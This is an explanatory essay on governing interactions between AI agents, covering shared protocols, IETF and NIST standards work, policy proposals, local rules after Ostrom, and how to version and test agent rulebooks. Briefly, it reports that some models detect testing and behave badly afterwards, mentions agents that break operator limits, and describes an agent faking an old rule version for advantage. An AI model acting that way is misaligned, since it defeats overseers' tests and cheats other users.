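Governments, standards bodies, the platforms where agents interact, and the agents or their owners could each write a rulebook, but each has a serious weakness as the only author. Nobody seems to have published a general code for how agents should treat one another by the end of 2026. The most promising arrangement is probably a short set of rules shared by every platform, with each platform adding its own local rules.

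### What the protocols settle

Agents already share several technical protocols, and *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) describes the main ones. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connected the computing cluster's agents to their tools. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 with over 50 partners, lets agents find and message one another. The x402 protocol, whose backers include Coinbase, Google, Visa and Stripe, handles small payments between agents.

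Suppose Ines and Tom each ask their own AI agent to book the same hotel room for the same weekend through the hotel's booking agent. Ines's agent books it first. Tom's agent then asks hers to give up the room because Tom uses a wheelchair and no other room has step-free access.

| Step | What covers it |
|---|---|
| Ines's agent checks her calendar | MCP sets the form of the request and the reply |
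| It asks the hotel's agent to hold the room | A2A carries the message, with an identifier for the task |
| The hotel's agent checks that Ines allowed the booking | An access token shows what her agent may do |
| Her agent pays a deposit | x402 transfers the money |
| Tom's agent asks hers to give up the room | A2A carries the request, but no protocol determines the answer |

Ines's agent could agree, refuse or ask for money, and each reply would be a valid message. Permissions don't help either, since both owners authorised their agents to book the room. The hotel might have its own policy, but another hotel might have a different one.

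Ruan looked for governance in OpenClaw, an open-source system whose users run agents across the internet. He drew up 64 yes-or-no indicators of the institutions a society needs, such as ways to settle disputes, and found at most 19% of them in place. Like OpenClaw, the protocols had plenty of technical infrastructure but very little governance. The indicators come from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory, and another theory would give a different percentage, but the hotel booking also suggests that governance is lacking.

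### What official bodies are doing

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, met in Vienna in July 2026 to consider forming a working group on agent communication. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), a draft record, report a non-binding vote of 154 to 51 for forming the group. But participants also voted 124 to 38 that the group's proposed scope was wrong.

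In any case, the group's work would not settle who gives way when agents conflict. *Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026) proposes a protocol for long-lasting sessions between agents, as well as access tokens that limit an agent to the operations its user permits. One participant objected to the draft charter's exclusion of "AI agent behavioral security". Another asked who would keep a lasting record of an agent's owner, since sessions end and credentials expire. *IETF Defers DAWN Charter Despite 12 Drafts and Broad Industry Support* (Hayes, 2026) reports that a separate group, on how agents discover each other, did not get its charter in July either.

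The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the government will contribute voluntary guidelines to inform the industry's work, so the initiative is not a plan for a government code.

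NIST's later work has also been about identity and control. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 27 October 2026) continued a series on how to identify agents and check what they may do. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), NIST and two security agencies, NSA and CISA, give ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that break their operator's limits without being told to. These practices help a developer control its own agents but do not cover how those agents should treat a rival developer's agents.

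The European Union comes closer to binding rules. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recognises the risks of interactions between agents and is tied to its AI Act. Developers must reduce those risks, but that requirement doesn't settle whether Ines's agent should yield.

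### Four proposals

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* summarises recommendations from September 2026 that came from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The foundation wants standard identifiers for agents, tests of how they behave with other systems, continuous monitoring with automatic containment, and incident reports. It would encourage good conduct through liability, insurance and purchasing standards. Most of these measures resemble the number plates, driving tests and insurance that accompany the Highway Code, so someone would still have to write the rulebook itself.

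*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, identifies who, if anyone, could deal with each risk, but makes no policy recommendations. It distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents have. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. In each successive setting, the organisation that deploys an agent can apply fewer of the controls.

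The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had over 100 contributors from 13 countries, sets research priorities. A companion report gives ten principles for managing agents, including traceable identity and stability when many agents interact. Bengio and colleagues call the consensus "not a policy document" and say that work on multi-agent systems is less mature than work on some of the other principles. A government that wrote a detailed code now would be making rules that the evidence does not yet support.

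Only *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to choose between Ines and Tom. It would let agents bid for shared resources in a special currency, and every user would start with the same amount. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Under his "envy test", a division is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own.

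Suppose Ines and Tom start with 100 credits each. The room is worth 30 credits more to Ines than her next-best option, and 60 more to Tom than his. Tom gets the room and pays Ines 20 credits, which leaves her with 120 and him with 80. This division passes the test because neither would swap. Ines would gain a room worth 30 credits more to her but lose 40 credits, while Tom would gain 40 credits but lose a room worth 60 more to him.

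It still seems wrong that Tom has to spend extra credits on a room he can enter. The auction treats his need as a strong preference, whereas a rule giving disabled guests priority for step-free rooms wouldn't require him to spend any. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that a more capable agent may bid more skilfully with the same budget, and that people without agents would have no say. Somebody must also write the auction's rules, including what is for sale and who receives credits.

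### Comparing the authors

| Author | Reach | Speed of revision | Legitimacy | How large firms could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Everyone in a territory, including the unwilling | Often years | Voters can remove lawmakers | By lobbying, or by writing the standards that law adopts |
| Standards bodies | Anyone who adopts the standard | Months to years | Open meetings and published drafts | By paying more people to take part |
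| Platforms | Every agent on the platform | Hours or days | Weak, since users rarely choose the terms | The platform may itself be a large firm |
| Agents or owners | Only those who agree | Seconds for agents, longer for owners | Consent of the parties, but not of outsiders | By getting better terms from weaker parties |

Only governments can bind an owner who refuses to take part, but they may hand the drafting to industry. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the US director of national intelligence may let industry leaders set up their own organisation for AI safety and security standards. These companies know the technology best, but they would also have an interest in rules that their own agents already satisfy, as the motoring groups did when they helped shape the 1925 Los Angeles traffic ordinance.

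A standards body's rules can apply across borders if companies use them. At the IETF meeting, 137 people offered to write or review drafts, but only 42 said they would implement the protocols. One participant asked why the communities behind MCP and A2A, which already work at scale, would rebuild on a new standard. Anyone could join the discussion, but eight of the nine people who proposed the group worked for Cisco, Alibaba, Nokia, Huawei or China Mobile. A small clinic where patients' agents compete for appointments is unlikely to send anyone to take part.

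Platforms can act fastest. The computing cluster's operator could adopt a deadline rule in an afternoon and block any agent that ignores it. An agent's owner who thinks the rule is unfair can leave, but that option is of little use if all their colleagues use the same cluster. A platform that runs its own agents could also write rules that favor them.

Negotiation is useful for details that affect only the parties, such as how two agents name their files, but it is a poor way to set general rules. Sellers' agents could agree to keep prices high. Tomašev and colleagues also cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Agents could bargain thousands of times a day, so a small advantage in each deal could add up.

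These possible authors have different weaknesses, so each could make up for some of the others'. Platforms could try out rules, a standards body could record the ones that work across several platforms, and governments could forbid abuses such as price-fixing and give courts a text to refer to. London drivers' arm signals moved from custom to an official booklet in much the same way.

### Many rulebooks or one

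The political scientist Elinor Ostrom made the best-known case for local rules in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and water. About a hundred fishers in Alanya, on the Turkish coast, had been quarrelling over the best places to fish, and they worked out a rota through a decade of trial and error. Each September they listed the fishing spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher then moved one spot east every day until January, and one spot west every day after that, so everyone got a turn at the good places.

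The rota was also easy to enforce. A fisher whose turn it was at a good spot would be there to catch anyone who had taken it, and the others would support him because they wanted the same protection. Officials in a distant capital could hardly have designed the rota, since it depended on knowing where the fish went and how far apart to set the nets.

Ostrom found similar features in other systems that had lasted. It was clear who could use the resource, the rules suited local conditions, and most of the people who had to follow them could help change them. Monitors answered to the users, and penalties started small. These findings favour separate rulebooks for agents too. "Earliest deadline first" may suit a computing cluster, but a clinic should put the sickest patient first, and its staff know better than a standards committee how to identify that patient.

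But Alanya's fishers lived in one town and met almost every day, while an agent may visit a platform once, for a few seconds. Ostrom's findings therefore apply better to a codebase that keeps the same owners for years than to the open internet.

Agents that work across platforms need compatible rules. Suppose an agent must book a flight and a hotel, and its owner wants both or neither. The airline's platform releases a seat after ten minutes unless the agent pays. The hotel's platform makes agents wait fifteen minutes before paying, in case another agent has a stronger claim. Each rule is reasonable on its own, but together they force the agent to pay for the flight before it knows whether it has the hotel. If 20 platforms each have their own rulebook, 190 pairs of rulebooks could conflict in this way.

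Tomašev and colleagues face the same difficulty with local markets, which agents from elsewhere could disrupt. They suggest strict protocols for credentials, registration and monitoring. Ostrom's answer for larger resources was to nest local organisations inside wider ones. For agents, a common core of rules could require every platform to publish its rules in the same form, state how long a reservation lasts, and specify which rulebook prevails in a conflict. It could also require an agent to stop and ask its owner if it cannot obey two platforms at once. Platforms could then rank their own rules below the core, as developers can with the ranked rulebooks for self-driving cars. The core would have to stay short, because all the platforms must agree on every rule in it.

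### Changing a rule while agents are running

Developers release updates at different times, and some owners put off installing them. Suppose the rule for editing a codebase changes from "the first agent to ask goes first" to "security fixes go first". Xavier's agent asks to edit a file for a routine change, and then Yara's asks to edit the same file for a security fix. If his agent still follows the old rule and hers follows the new one, both go ahead and their edits clash. If his follows the new rule and hers the old one, both wait.

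If a share *q* of the agents have updated, the chance that two agents meeting at random follow different versions is 2*q*(1 − *q*). This is 50% when half have updated and still 18% when nine in ten have.

Version numbers remove most of the danger of agents following different versions of the rulebook. When two agents meet, each lists the versions it can follow, and they use the newest one they share. This requires backward compatibility, meaning that an updated agent can still follow the old rule when it meets one that has not updated. Some changes don't require agents to agree on a version. For example, if the rulebook raises the notice for cancelling a job from ten minutes to fifteen, an agent that gives fifteen satisfies both versions.

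An exploiter could pretend to know only the old version whenever the old rule favours it. In 2014, researchers at Google demonstrated a related problem in web security, where an attacker could push browsers and websites back to a 1996 encryption protocol and exploit its flaws. A rulebook therefore needs an announced date after which platforms refuse the old version. It should also cover work in progress, for example by letting a task finish under the version it started with. Removing a feature needs as much notice as changing one. In July 2026 the next version of MCP was due to drop its session identifiers, so any software that used them to link requests would need another method.

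Some agents, like two approaching drivers, cannot compare versions of the rulebook before they act. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, it stopped traffic first. Agents could use an interim version under which an agent goes ahead only if both the old and new rules give it priority. Otherwise, it waits and asks the codebase's operator. The table shows what happens to the two agents.

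| | Yara's agent: old | Yara's agent: interim | Yara's agent: new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Xavier's agent: old** | His goes | His goes | Both go and clash |
| **Xavier's agent: interim** | Both wait | Both wait | Hers goes |
| **Xavier's agent: new** | Both wait | Both wait | Hers goes |

When a rulebook is revised, the only clash is between agents using the old version and agents using the new one. Announcing two dates can prevent it. Every agent must stop using the old version by the first date, and agents may adopt the new version from the second, later date. Agents have to wait between the two dates, but only in cases where the versions disagree. Raft, a method that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014 for keeping copies of a database in agreement, uses the same idea. While the list of servers is changing, a decision needs a majority of the old list and a majority of the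 new one.

The dates are useful only if the agents follow the version they claim. A conformance test would put each agent through a published set of encounters, including the one between Xavier's and Yara's agents, and compare its choices with the correct ones. Agents built on language models can act differently each time, so passing once is weak evidence. If an agent makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, its developer can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of such encounters. The developer would have to repeat the test after every new release of the model, even if the rulebook had not changed.

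Bengio and colleagues warn that some models can tell when someone is testing them, so an agent that passes a test may still behave badly afterwards. Platforms should also check their logs of real encounters, especially in the first days after a switch to a new version of the rulebook, when an agent with the wrong version can do the most damage.
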